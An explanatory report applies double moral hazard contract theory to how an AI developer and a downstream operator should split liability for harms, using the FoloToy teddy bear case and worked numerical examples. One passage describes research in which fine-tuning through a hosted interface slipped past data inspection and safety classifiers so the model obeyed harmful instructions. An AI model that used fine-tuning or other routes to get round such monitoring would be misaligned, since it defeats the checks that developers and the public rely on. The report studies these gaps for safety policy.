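# Contracts for a downstream operator's safety effort when both sides' effort is hidden

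## The two parties, their safeguards and what each can observe

Many companies that sell AI products license a model from the company that trained it and build it into a toy, a help desk or a coding tool. In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others, and the operator is the downstream company that runs it in a product or service. Either can lower the chance that the product hurts somebody by using safeguards such as filters, access checks, human review and logging. A party's effort is what it spends on safeguards in money, staff or lost business.

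Each company sees only part of the other's effort and can prove even less of it. Either company has less reason to be careful if it expects the other to pay for any accident. Economists call this moral hazard, the incentive to do too little when one's effort is hidden and others bear part of the result. When both parties to a contract make hidden efforts that affect the result, the problem is called double moral hazard. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, in warranties, sharecropping, franchising and the outsourcing of security. Nobody appears to have published a model of exactly this contract between an AI developer and an operator, so most of the relevant results come from general contract theory and apply to AI only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

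### A teddy bear and its model

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside. The bear sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. In the autumn of 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, so OpenAI was the developer and FoloToy was the operator.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested Kumma and two rival toys for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where in the house to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched the bear to a model from another developer, Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its usage policies.

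A developer such as OpenAI trains its model to refuse some requests, tests it for dangerous behaviour and repairs faults in later versions. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) give the example of a model that refuses to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it also gives operators some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations.

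The operator is closer to the user. It can filter the model's inputs and outputs, check who is using the product, have staff read samples of conversations, and keep logs for working out later what went wrong. A toymaker also knows that its customers are small children, which a general-purpose model cannot reliably detect. Miko 3, one of the rival toys, has an age setting and often referred awkward questions to a grown-up, but with the age set to 5 its answers still included where to find matches.

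The operator's own measures probably matter a good deal. Another rival, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects that Kumma answered. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and if both toys used OpenAI's models, much of the difference came from the toymakers. The comparison is rough, though, because Curio does not disclose which model its toy runs on.

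The developer's work matters too, and what happened next shows how hard it is to distinguish from the operator's. FoloToy withdrew its toys, announced a company-wide safety audit, and resumed sales after what it described as a full week of review. It credited stronger content filters and new safety rules. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore noted that the bear's web portal now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, and he suspected that most of the overhaul was the change of model. His evidence was only a menu on the portal, but FoloToy gave the public no better evidence, so an outsider who found the bear improved could not have told which company was responsible.

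### What a party can prove, what it can only see, and what it cannot see

Contract theorists distinguish between knowing something and being able to enforce a contract that depends on it. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, uses "verifiable" for anything on which the parties can write an enforceable contract. Courts enforce such contracts by punishing a breach that somebody can prove with public information (Rasmusen 2005, *Moral Hazard*).

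Suppose that OpenAI's contract required FoloToy to pass every reply through OpenAI's detection tool before the bear spoke it. This clause is hypothetical, because Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers must use such tools or do use them. If the tool ran on OpenAI's servers, both companies would have a record of each call, and an arbitrator could compare the number of calls with the number of replies. That part of the operator's effort would therefore be verifiable, which makes it easy to contract for. Rasmusen describes a "forcing contract", which pays the agreed sum only if the effort took place. A penalty slightly larger than the cost of the safeguard has the same effect.

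Suppose engineers from the two companies had talked every day during the week of the audit. OpenAI's engineers might have concluded, correctly, that the review was thin. They would still have had little evidence to show an arbitrator beyond their opinion, because "rigorous", FoloToy's word for its review, has no agreed measure. In this case, the developer observes the operator's effort but cannot prove it. It can act on what it knows where the contract allows, for instance by declining to renew, but it cannot collect a penalty that depends on how thorough the audit was.

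Other effort produces no evidence that the developer can see. OpenAI does not observe how attentively an employee in Singapore reads the conversations that a filter has flagged, or whether anybody tested the bear on a four-year-old's odd phrasings before launch. For effort of this kind, a contract can depend only on whether a harm occurs.

Which of these categories a safeguard falls into depends heavily on where the model runs. The category can also be changed, at a cost. For example, a signed log can make an otherwise invisible human review verifiable.

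### Where the model runs

With a hosted interface (an API), the model stays on the developer's computers and the operator sends it requests over the internet. The developer can inspect every prompt and reply, and OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that flag suspect text, over this traffic. This is the most a developer can see, and it leaves large gaps. OpenAI can't tell from its servers whether a child heard a reply or FoloToy's own filter blocked it. The text alone is also weak evidence of whether the speaker is a child or an adult.

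An operator can deliberately make its conduct harder for the developer to observe. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4, training it further on a small dataset of their own. The altered model followed harmful instructions, and the procedure evaded both the inspection of the training data and the classifiers. Williams and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning even on benign datasets can weaken a model's safety training, so an operator may undo part of the developer's work without either of them noticing.

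A hosted interface may not even reveal who the operator is. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, by Landymore, describes a later study in which PIRG's researchers signed up for access with five developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore considers whether the claim is false, FoloToy opened a new account under another name, or it runs one of OpenAI's downloadable models. No public evidence settles which explanation is correct.

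Sign-up questions mostly address a party's hidden type, meaning what it already knows about itself before signing the contract, such as that it is careless or incompetent. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, and the remedy is to screen operators before they sign. Hidden effort is a separate problem because it concerns what a party does, or fails to do, after signing, and screening does nothing to keep a good operator's filters running then.

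Some operators run the model in their own cloud, on machines rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The developer then sees only what the operator and the cloud company agree to pass on. This will probably include total usage, because fees tend to depend on it. It need not include the conversations, and a bank or hospital may choose this arrangement to keep them within its own systems. A developer might know that an operator made two million requests in March but not what any of them contained.

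The developer can observe least when operators can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An operator that has copied the weights can run the model anywhere, change it, and choose whether to report back. Williams and colleagues note that developers are less likely to have oversight or control over changes to such open models. Their paper deals only with firms that modify a model, but the developer can see just as little of what a firm does if it runs the weights unchanged. The operator can examine and test the model more closely with the weights than through an interface, and Williams and colleagues think it may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes.

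### An example in numbers

The figures in this example are invented, and all sums are in millions of dollars. If the harm occurs, the developer and the operator must together pay 100 to outside victims. If neither party maintains safeguards, the probability of harm is 0.5. Each party can maintain a set of safeguards that costs it 12 and reduces the probability by 0.2, whatever the other party does.

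| Who maintains safeguards | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One party | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Both | 0.1 | 10 | 24 | 34 |

Each set of safeguards costs 12 and reduces expected harm by 20, so expected harm plus the cost of safeguards is lowest, at 34, when both parties act. Economists call the efforts that minimise this total, as if all effort were verifiable, the first best. There is still a one-in-ten chance of harm when both parties act, and even if both do nothing they avoid harm half the time, so neither a harm nor its absence proves what either party did.

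### When only the operator's effort matters

Suppose the developer has no safeguards of its own to maintain. The operator's safeguards then reduce the pair's total cost from 50 to 42. But if the developer pays for every harm, those safeguards cost the operator 12 and save it nothing, so it skips them. This ordinary, one-sided form of moral hazard leaves the pair worse off by 8.

The standard solution is to make the operator bear the whole loss. The operator then compares an expected loss of 50 without safeguards to an expected loss of 30 plus a safeguard cost of 12, and maintains the safeguards even though nobody is watching. The developer can lower the licence fee by a fixed amount to make the deal acceptable. This doesn't change the comparison, because the discount is the same whether or not the operator takes care. Stole describes this arrangement as selling the enterprise to the agent,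 the party whose effort is hidden. The agent keeps everything the enterprise yields, less a fixed payment, so it chooses the first-best effort in its own interest.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. So if the cure works, audits and log inspections in the example would add cost without any benefit.

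The cure works only if the operator can pay 100 and is risk-neutral. A large company with many products may come close to risk neutrality, but a small toymaker does not. Even with its safeguards in place, the toymaker would face a 30 per cent chance of owing 100, and it would gladly pay more than the expected 30 to avoid that risk. If its effort were verifiable, the best contract would require the safeguards and leave the whole risk with a developer that could bear it more easily. When its effort is hidden, insuring the toymaker that fully removes its reason to be careful.

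*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives the best contract under this tension. It assumes a risk-averse agent, because with a risk-neutral one the parties can avoid moral hazard altogether. In the solution, as Stole sets it out, the agent earns more after outcomes that are relatively more frequent when it has worked hard. To give the agent this incentive, the contract makes it bear some risk that the other party could have borne at a lower cost.

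In the example, an operator that bears a share of 0.6 of the loss saves 0.6 × 20 = 12 by maintaining its safeguards. This just covers their cost, so the operator still has a reason to maintain them. It owes 60 after a harm, instead of the 100 it would owe if it bore the whole loss, and the variance of what it pays is 36 per cent as large. The developer bears the other 40, which doesn't damage either party's incentives as long as the developer has no safety effort of its own to make.

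### Why the developer's effort is hidden too

The developer has plenty to do, and FoloToy can see very little of it. The toymaker receives the model's replies but does not see how many hours OpenAI's staff spent testing the model, which tests they dropped to meet a launch date, or which known faults they left for the next version. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream firms may have only partial knowledge of how a model was developed and limited access to it. Sampling the replies is of limited help. Murray and colleagues found that the same toy could answer the same question differently on different occasions, so neither one bad answer nor a run of good ones shows how carefully the model was trained.

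Rasmusen lists the upkeep of a building twice among the standard cases of hidden effort, once with the tenant's effort hidden and once with the landlord's. A lease in which both are hidden has double moral hazard. A developer and an operator are in that position with respect to the same accident.

A harm is therefore weak evidence of who neglected what. Suppose an arbitrator initially thinks each party is as likely as not to have maintained its safeguards, independently of the other. After a harm in the running example, the arbitrator should put the chance that both neglected them at about 42 per cent, that only the operator did at 25 per cent, that only the developer did at 25 per cent, and that neither did at about 8 per cent. The probability of fault has risen from one half to two thirds for each party, which is too weak a basis for finding either at fault and gives no reason to suspect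 one more than the other.

It also means that making one party bear the whole loss does not work. If the operator bears all 100, it maintains its safeguards, but the developer's safeguards now cost the developer 12 and save it nothing. The developer drops them, and the total stays at 42 when it could have been 34. If the developer bears all 100 instead, it maintains its safeguards and the operator drops its own. Each party must bear a large share of the loss for its safeguards to be worth their cost, and the two shares cannot add up to more than the whole.

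## Why dividing the loss cannot fully motivate both parties

The argument that no division of the loss gives both companies full incentives rests on four premises:

1. Both companies' efforts are hidden, so neither can prove what the other did.
2. What each company pays can depend only on whether a harm occurs.
3. The two payments add up to exactly the loss, with nothing going to or coming from outsiders. Economists call this budget balance.
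4. Each company acts for itself, and maintains a safeguard only if doing so saves that company at least what it costs.

Suppose the operator is deciding whether to spend one more dollar on safeguards. The pair gains if that dollar reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. But the operator counts only its own share of the reduction, so it is certain to make the right choice for the pair only if its share is 1. The same is true of the developer. Fully motivating both would require shares that add up to 2, but under budget balance they add up to 1.

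In the running example, let s be the operator's share of the loss. As before, the operator acts only if 20s ≥ 12, or s ≥ 0.6. An inequality like this is called an incentive constraint. The developer bears the remaining 1 − s and acts only if 1 − s ≥ 0.6, or s ≤ 0.4, so no share satisfies both constraints.

| Operator's share of the loss | Who maintains safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Developer only | 42 |
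| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Neither | 50 |
| 0.6 to 1 | Operator only | 42 |

The equal split is among the worst choices here, though negotiators might choose it because it looks fair. Each company would spend 12 to save itself 10, so neither spends anything. The best the pair can do is to give one company at least 0.6 of the loss and accept that the other will be idle. The total cost is then 42, instead of the 34 it would be if both made the effort. Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, prove this for two partners who can either work or shirk. If no split gets both to work, the partners can do no better in a single dealing than to have only the more productive one work.

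Some recent writing on AI liability gives advice that is sound for one party but cannot be followed for two at once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that deploy AI and decide how carefully to verify what it does. Each company bears only a fraction of the social cost of its failures, and its effort vanishes as that fraction approaches zero. A social planner would set the fraction to 1. Under budget balance, however, any exposure a contract adds for one party is taken from the other, so a contract that did this for the operator would leave the developer bearing nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without exposure encourages that party to underinvest.

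### Why a more elaborate contract does not help

Bonuses, deductibles or a sliding scale cannot fix this if the contract can depend only on whether a harm occurred. Such a contract can set only what the operator pays if there is no harm and what it pays if there is one. Any such pair of payments is equivalent to a fixed fee plus a share of the loss.

For instance, an operator might pay a licence fee of 15 in all cases and another 60 after a harm. Alternatively, it might pay a fee of 75 and get 60 back if no harm occurs. Under both contracts the operator pays 15 without a harm and 75 after one, and its share of the loss is 0.6, although the second contract sounds more generous. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) states the general result that a contract on a yes-or-no outcome loses nothing by being linear, for any number of agents. When harms vary in size, payments can depend on that size, and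 a simple share is then not always the best form.

As in the one-sided case, the fixed fee does not affect who acts, but it changes who gains. With s = 0.6 and only the operator acting, the operator's expected cost is 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 and the developer's is 0.3 × 40 = 12. Reducing the licence fee by 9 would make both costs 21, but the total would still be 42. Carroll and Bolte (2023) use the same fact in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* to move payoffs from one party to the other by adding a constant to the contract.

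A fee can motivate the developer if it isn't fixed in advance. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, and then each firm bargains with it over the access fee. A safer language model is worth more to the firms, so the provider has a reason to invest even though, in the main version of Tsoy's model, it bears none of the cost of accidents. It may still invest too little, because the fees don't fully compensate it for the gains.

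This mechanism would not help much with FoloToy's bear, because it works only if the firms know how safe the model is when they bargain.

A toymaker that sees only the replies doesn't know that, so Tsoy's model avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that effort is hidden. The model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic ones.

### Effort that comes in degrees, and Holmström's theorem

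Many safeguards aren't all-or-nothing. A company can pay for ten hours of human review or for a thousand. Let e_O and e_D be what the operator and the developer spend, and let P be the probability of harm, which falls smoothly, and ever more slowly, as either spends more. The first best minimises 100P + e_O + e_D. If both companies should spend something, this requires

100 × (−∂P/∂e_O) = 1 and 100 × (−∂P/∂e_D) = 1.

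In words, each company should keep spending until its last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. But the operator minimises only its own cost, 100sP + e_O, and the developer minimises 100(1 − s)P + e_D, so they stop where

s × 100 × (−∂P/∂e_O) = 1 and (1 − s) × 100 × (−∂P/∂e_D) = 1.

These conditions match the first best only if s = 1 and 1 − s = 1. With an equal split, each company stops once another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than two dollars, so it passes up a measure that would save the pair $1.50 for every dollar spent. Unlike in the table, both companies make some effort here, but too little.

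Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a more general version for teams of any size that produce something together and divide it. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lists the assumptions:

- Each of two or more members chooses an effort on a continuous scale.
- Output depends only on these efforts, without any luck. It rises smoothly with each member's effort, and at a rate that never increases.
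- Each member cares only about their pay minus the cost of their own effort, and this cost rises smoothly at a rate that never decreases.
- The efficient efforts are all positive and leave the team with a surplus.
- Pay depends only on total output, and always adds up to it.

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, because at least one member would always gain by changing only their own effort.

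Border points out that first-order conditions like those above don't quite prove this, because they cover only smooth pay rules. A team could try a rule that cuts pay sharply as soon as output falls below the efficient level. The full proof covers such rules too. Suppose one member of a two-person team slacks just enough to reduce output by a dollar. At the efficient efforts, this saves that member about a dollar of effort, so deterring it takes a pay cut of about a dollar. But output doesn't show which member slacked, so the rule has to cut both members' pay by that much. Total pay must then fall by about two dollars when output has fallen by only one, which a balanced budget doesn't allow.

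The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the AI contract, because it assumes that effort determines output with certainty, whereas harm is partly luck. The AI case is easier because a contract on a yes-or-no harm contains only a fee and a share, so there are no sharp drops and the first-order conditions are enough. Luck also weakens the sharp-drop rules. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, explains that they work by making every member decisive, since a little slacking is certain to bring output below the threshold. With random noise, a little slacking only makes a bad result slightly more likely, so the incentive to free-ride returns.

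The assumption about money matters. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that members who dislike risk can sometimes reach the first best with a balanced budget. If output is too low, the team takes a large sum from one randomly chosen member and gives it to the others. Each member dreads this lottery more than a certain loss of the same average amount, so the threat is larger than the sum of money missing. This works if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose.

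In the licensing example, the companies could toss a coin after a harm to decide which of them pays the whole 100. A risk-neutral company would treat this as a bill of 50 and skip its safeguards. A company that would rather pay 60 for certain than face the toss would have a reason to maintain them. But a large developer is probably close to risk-neutral, so the lottery would need to give it a 60 per cent chance of paying, and the operator would need to dread its own 40 per cent chance as much as a certain bill of 60. In Rasmusen's model, the lottery never takes place if everybody works, because output is certain. Here, harm would occur in one period in ten even if both companies were fully careful, and losing the lottery that followed might ruin a small toymaker.

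### When sharing does work

With all-or-nothing safeguards, dividing the loss sometimes succeeds completely. Let c_O and c_D be the costs of the two companies' safeguards, Δ_O and Δ_D the amounts by which they reduce the probability of harm, and L the loss. If the effects add up, the operator needs a share of at least c_O/(Δ_O L) and the developer needs at least c_D/(Δ_D L). The two shares fit into one whole if

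c_O/Δ_O + c_D/Δ_D ≤ L.

In the example, each term is 12/0.2 = 60, and the sum of 120 exceeds the loss of 100. If each set of safeguards cost 8 instead, the sum would be 80. Both companies would then act if the operator's share were anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the total would be 26, which is the first best.

This is consistent with the result for effort that varies by degree. There, the last dollar of efficient spending prevents only a dollar of expected loss, so a company that bears less than the whole loss always prefers to save it. But a company that bears half the loss still gains from a safeguard that costs 8 and prevents 20 of expected harm, because its share of the benefit is 10. If the companies are alike, dividing the loss can motivate both only if each safeguard prevents at least twice its cost.

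Suppose the operator's safeguards cost 5 and the developer's cost 14, and each still reduces the probability of the loss by 0.2. The operator must then bear at least 25 of the loss to be motivated, and the developer at least 70. These add up to 95, which is less than the full loss of 100, so sharing can work, but only if the operator bears between 25 and 30 per cent. Under an equal split, the developer would not adopt its safeguards. It needs the larger share because its safeguards cost more for the protection they give, whether or not it is more to blame.

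Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same condition for their two partners, and cover efforts that reinforce each other by measuring what each partner adds when the other is already working. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) uses the same formula for larger groups, in which each agent's share is its cost divided by what it adds. The condition guarantees that neither company wants to stop if the other is acting. There may also be an equilibrium in which each company is idle because the other is, but not when the effects of their efforts simply add up. For example, with safeguards costing 8 and an equal split, each company saves 10 by acting, whatever the other does.

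Losses outside the contract also help. Suppose that safeguards again cost 12, but a harm also costs each company 10 in lost customers. If the companies split the loss of 100 equally, each has 60 at stake, which is just enough to motivate both. FoloToy and OpenAI both received bad publicity over the bear, so their real incentives were probably stronger than any damages clause alone would make them.

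How often the condition holds in practice depends on the safeguard. Running every reply through a detection tool is close to a yes-or-no decision, and a modest share of the loss might be enough to get a company to do it. Companies can review flagged conversations more or less carefully, so the same contract could get both to run their detection tools but still leave both putting too little effort into review.

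### Which premise each remedy gives up

Payments to outsiders break budget balance. In the original example, each company needs 60 at stake, so the pair must lose 120 after a harm. The victims receive 100, and an outsider must receive the other 20. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for a team to have a principal, who can run a scheme in which the members' pay doesn't add up to what they produce.

Audits drop the premise that payment depends only on whether a harm occurs. They may not need to measure effort exactly. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a balanced-budget rule that gets efficient effort from every partner, using only a ranking of their efforts that a contract can depend on. For the developer and the operator, this would mean an arbitrator who could tell, with some accuracy, which of them had been more careful. A buyout option also drops the premise, because what the companies pay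 then depends on a choice that one of them makes after seeing something of the other's conduct.

When companies deal repeatedly, each can also lose future business. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes repetition as a simple solution that achieves the first best through self-enforcing bonuses. Kobayashi and colleagues are less optimistic, and their setting is closer to this one because their partners see only whether the result was good or bad. To keep both partners working, a bad result has to worsen both partners' prospects, but bad results sometimes happen even when both have worked. With the numbers of the original example, their formula gives very patient partners a best total of 36 per period, which recovers 6 of the 8 that the companies lose in a single dealing. If the companies are impatient, repetition may not help.

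The premise that each party acts for itself is the hardest to design around, although it isn't always true. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested it on AI agents that could keep a reward or give up points to uncover a hazard facing another agent. Three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, began giving up points at close to the share of the team's reward that the theory predicts. But Opus also gave up points in 46 per cent of the decisions where doing so left it worse off overall, and Fable 5 did in 98 per cent, although both models understood the payoffs. The models were playing a short game for points, whereas companies answer to shareholders, so the result would bear on a licensing contract mainly if the companies left decisions about safeguards to such agents.

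## How the loss or revenue should be divided

If the companies have no outsider to pay, no audit and no buyout option, they can choose only how to split the loss, and at least one of them will usually make too little effort. The second best, which is economists' term for the best result a contract can reach when effort is hidden, then depends only on the operator's share of the loss, s.

### The best share when effort comes in degrees

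Each company now chooses how far to cut the probability of harm, and each further cut costs more than the one before. Cutting it by x costs ½kx², where k measures how expensive that company's safety effort is. With k = 500, the first cut of 0.1 costs 2.5 and the next costs 7.5, so a cut of 0.2 costs 10, slightly less than the 12 in the all-or-nothing example. As before, the loss is 100 and the probability of harm without any effort is 0.5.

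The operator saves 100s for each unit by which it cuts the probability. It stops when the next bit of effort would cost more than that, at x_O = 100s/k_O. The developer stops at x_D = 100(1 − s)/k_D. In the first best they would go on to 100/k_O and 100/k_D. Putting these efforts into the total cost gives

total cost = first-best cost + 5,000 × [(1 − s)²/k_O + s²/k_D].

The term with k_O is the waste from the operator's missing effort, and the term with k_D is the waste from the developer's. Their sum is smallest at

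s* = k_D/(k_D + k_O).

So the company whose effort is cheaper should bear more of the loss. If k is 500 for both, the best split is equal:

| Arrangement | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal split | 0.3 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| All the loss on one company | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No effort | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

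Splitting the loss equally leaves the same probability of harm as putting it all on one company, but at half the cost. Each company makes only the first half of its effort, which is cheaper than the second half.

With all-or-nothing safeguards, neither company made any effort under an equal split, and the company with the more expensive safeguards needed the larger share, because a share had no effect until it reached a threshold. When effort comes in degrees, half the incentive produces half the effort and, in this example, three quarters of the net benefit, so the loss should go where it produces the most effort. A negotiator therefore has to know which kind of safeguard matters most before choosing a share. An equal split could be a bad mistake if the main worry is whether a toymaker will switch on a detection tool at all, but it may be about right if the worry is how many hours the toymaker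 spends reviewing conversations.

Nobody knows k precisely, but small errors raise the total only slightly when effort can vary by degrees. In the example, a share of 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the total from 35 to 35.2.

Sharing also gains little when one side's effort matters much more. Suppose the developer's effort is four times as expensive, with k_D = 2,000. The total is lowest, at 39.5, when the operator's share is 0.8. It is 40 if the operator bears everything and about 40.6 under an equal split, so an equal split is worse than not sharing.

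*Revisiting the Eswaran-Kotwal Model of Tenancy* (Ghatak and Mookherjee, 2023) derives the same formula for sharecropping, in which a tenant pays the landlord with part of the crop. The landlord manages (choosing crops, buying seed, selling the harvest) and the tenant cultivates. If a unit of the landlord's effort raises the chance of a good harvest by α and a unit of the tenant's raises it by β, the tenant's best share is β²/(α² + β²), which is s* written in terms of the productivity of effort instead of its cost.

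They also compare sharing with having one person do both jobs. That person bears the whole result, so he has full incentive to work, but he is worse than a specialist at the other's job. If both jobs matter equally and neither party's time has another use, sharing is better only if he is less than about 71 per cent as productive as the specialist at that job. If effort were verifiable, dividing the work would be better whenever he was even slightly less productive. If a developer can filter for child users nearly as well as a toymaker, it should therefore consider doing the filtering itself and bearing the loss. It probably can't do this for safeguards that depend on knowing the customers.

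### Warranties and indemnities

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, ask why a warranty usually covers only part of the buyer's loss. In their model, the seller chooses how well to build the product and the buyer separately chooses how well to look after it. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, works through the argument with a risk-neutral buyer and seller, so the partial coverage does not depend on either side wanting insurance.

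The best warranty covers only part of the loss. Under full coverage, the seller builds the product as well as it should, but the buyer takes no care. If the seller reduces the coverage slightly, it also spends slightly less on quality, which does almost no damage because its last dollar of spending prevented only about a dollar of loss. The buyer begins to take some care, and the two are better off together because the first dollar of care prevents much more than a dollar of loss. The same reasoning in reverse shows that some coverage is better than none. Wehrt adds the condition that more coverage must raise the seller's effort and lower the buyer's, which can fail if one party's effort changes how much the other's is worth.

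In the example with k = 500, suppose the operator at first bears the whole loss and the companies then move 1 per cent of it to the developer. The developer's new effort is worth about $199,000 after its cost, and the operator's reduced effort costs the pair about $1,000.

An indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses, works the same way. Suppose injured customers sue FoloToy, and OpenAI has promised to reimburse 40 per cent of what FoloToy has to pay. This is a warranty with 40 per cent coverage, so s = 0.6. A full indemnity would put the whole loss on the developer. Without an indemnity, the operator would bear the whole loss if the victims can't sue the developer directly.

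The main difference is that the buyer of a faulty car suffers the loss, whereas outsiders suffer the harm from an AI product. This doesn't change the best share as long as the two companies pay the full 100. If victims rarely sue, both companies' shares apply to a smaller sum, so both put in less effort. *Quality implications of warranties in a supply chain* (2005) is closer to licensing in one respect, because its buyer is itself a manufacturer that makes some of the final product's components, much as an operator adds its own filters to a developer's model.

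Real warranties also use exclusions. Wehrt describes contracts that exclude aggressive use or neglected maintenance, and others that lapse if the buyer opens the product. Internal parts that the buyer cannot affect often have longer coverage. In 1981, the legal scholar George Priest explained such terms as a way to assign each risk to the party that controls it. An AI indemnity could similarly exclude harms that occur after an operator fine-tunes the model, and fully cover harms from faults that no operator could have found or blocked.

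An exclusion works only for risks that depend on one party. Wehrt's counterexample is a car engine, which needs both good adjustment by the manufacturer and sensible driving. Kumma's answers about matches are similar. Better work by either OpenAI or FoloToy might have prevented them, so an exclusion can't neatly assign that risk to one company.

### Coverage that falls over time

Many warranties cover only the first year of a product that lasts ten. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) explains this with a two-period model. The seller chooses quality once, before the sale, but the buyer chooses how much care to take in each period. Coverage should generally fall over time, and under certain conditions a two-period warranty achieves the first best.

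Those conditions are hard to meet. Coricelli and Luini, in *Double Moral Hazard* (1999), point out that the first best cannot be achieved if the seller's quality, the buyer's early care and the buyer's later care all matter. If early care doesn't matter, because new products fail only when the seller has made them badly, the seller can pay for early failures without making the buyer careless, and the buyer can bear the later ones. If quality also affects later failures, the seller's payment for early failures has to exceed the buyer's loss, to make up for the later failures that the seller doesn't pay for.

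A developer that releases a model's weights for download is in roughly the seller's position, since it can't improve the copies that operators already hold. It could give an indemnity that starts high and falls as the operator's upkeep becomes more important. This arrangement suits a hosted model less well, because the developer keeps changing the model and running classifiers on the traffic, and so needs a continuing stake. Resetting the indemnity to its starting level with each new version would preserve some of the arrangement, though nobody seems to have worked out how well this would work.

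Short warranties are only weak evidence that sellers had double moral hazard in mind. In Wehrt's alternative explanation, sellers keep their promises only to protect their reputations. Defects that appear late damage a reputation slowly, so a seller would need a high price to justify honouring a long warranty, and buyers would rather go without the long warranty than pay it.

### Whether the share should be constant

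When the size of the loss or revenue varies, the companies could use a bonus, a deductible or a sliding scale instead of only a fee and a share. Yet many real contracts use a constant percentage. In franchising, for example, a local business runs an outlet under a national brand and pays the brand's owner a royalty, usually a percentage of its revenue. The royalty gives the owner a reason to keep advertising, and leaves the local business enough revenue to have a reason to run the outlet well.

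Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, show that such a linear contract can be optimal. As Carroll and Bolte explain, the proof assumes that the two efforts affect output only through one combined quantity, which might be called overall quality. Under any contract, a small rise in quality above the level the parties' efforts produce increases expected output by some amount and the agent's expected pay by some fraction of that amount. A linear contract with that fraction as the agent's share gives both parties the same marginal incentives as the original contract, so it can support the same efforts.

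Kim and Wang (1998) object, in *Linear contracts and the double moral-hazard*, that the argument doesn't favour linear contracts over others. A deductible can give the same incentives. Suppose that a harm costs either 20 or 100, with equal chances, and that safeguards affect only whether the harm happens. If the operator pays half of any loss, it pays 10 or 50 after a harm, which is 30 on average. If it pays the first 40 of any loss, it pays 20 or 40, which is also 30 on average. Both contracts therefore produce the same effort from both companies. Kim and Wang also find that when the agent is risk-averse, the best contract is unique and isn't linear.

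The assumption about a single combined quantity also matters. If the operator's staff could catch a problem early and reduce a loss of 100 to 20, the operator would save 40 under the half share but only 20 under the deductible.

Carroll and Bolte give a better reason for a constant share. It protects the parties when they don't know everything the other might do. Suppose a contract gives the agent a quarter of output and the other party, the principal, three quarters. If the agent knows a way to secure an expected payoff of 1,000, it will do at least that well. Its quarter must then be worth at least 1,000 on average, so the principal's three quarters must be worth at least 3,000. This holds whatever the agent does and whatever its effort costs.

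The same reasoning applies to losses. In the equal split with k = 500, the operator's expected cost is 17.5, made up of 15 for its half of the harm and 2.5 for its safeguards. Suppose the developer has done its part and knows that the operator can achieve this. The operator may have an alternative that the developer doesn't know about, but it would prefer that alternative only if its total expected cost were below 17.5. Its half of the expected harm, and therefore the developer's half, could not exceed 17.5. The deductible gives a weaker guarantee, because the operator could keep its own expected cost to 17.5 by replacing small harms with fewer large ones, and the developer could then expect to pay as much as 26.25.

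In Carroll and Bolte's basic model, the parties sign the contract, the principal decides whether to supply a costly input, and then the agent acts. The model measures a contract by the expected payoffs it guarantees in the worst case, over all the actions the agent might have. Both parties are risk-neutral and neither has limited liability, so there is no cap on what either can be made to pay. If any contract gives both parties an acceptable guarantee, some linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee. The order of moves fits AI licensing fairly well, since a developer trains a model before an operator deploys it, but the assumption of uncapped liability is a poor fit for a small toymaker.

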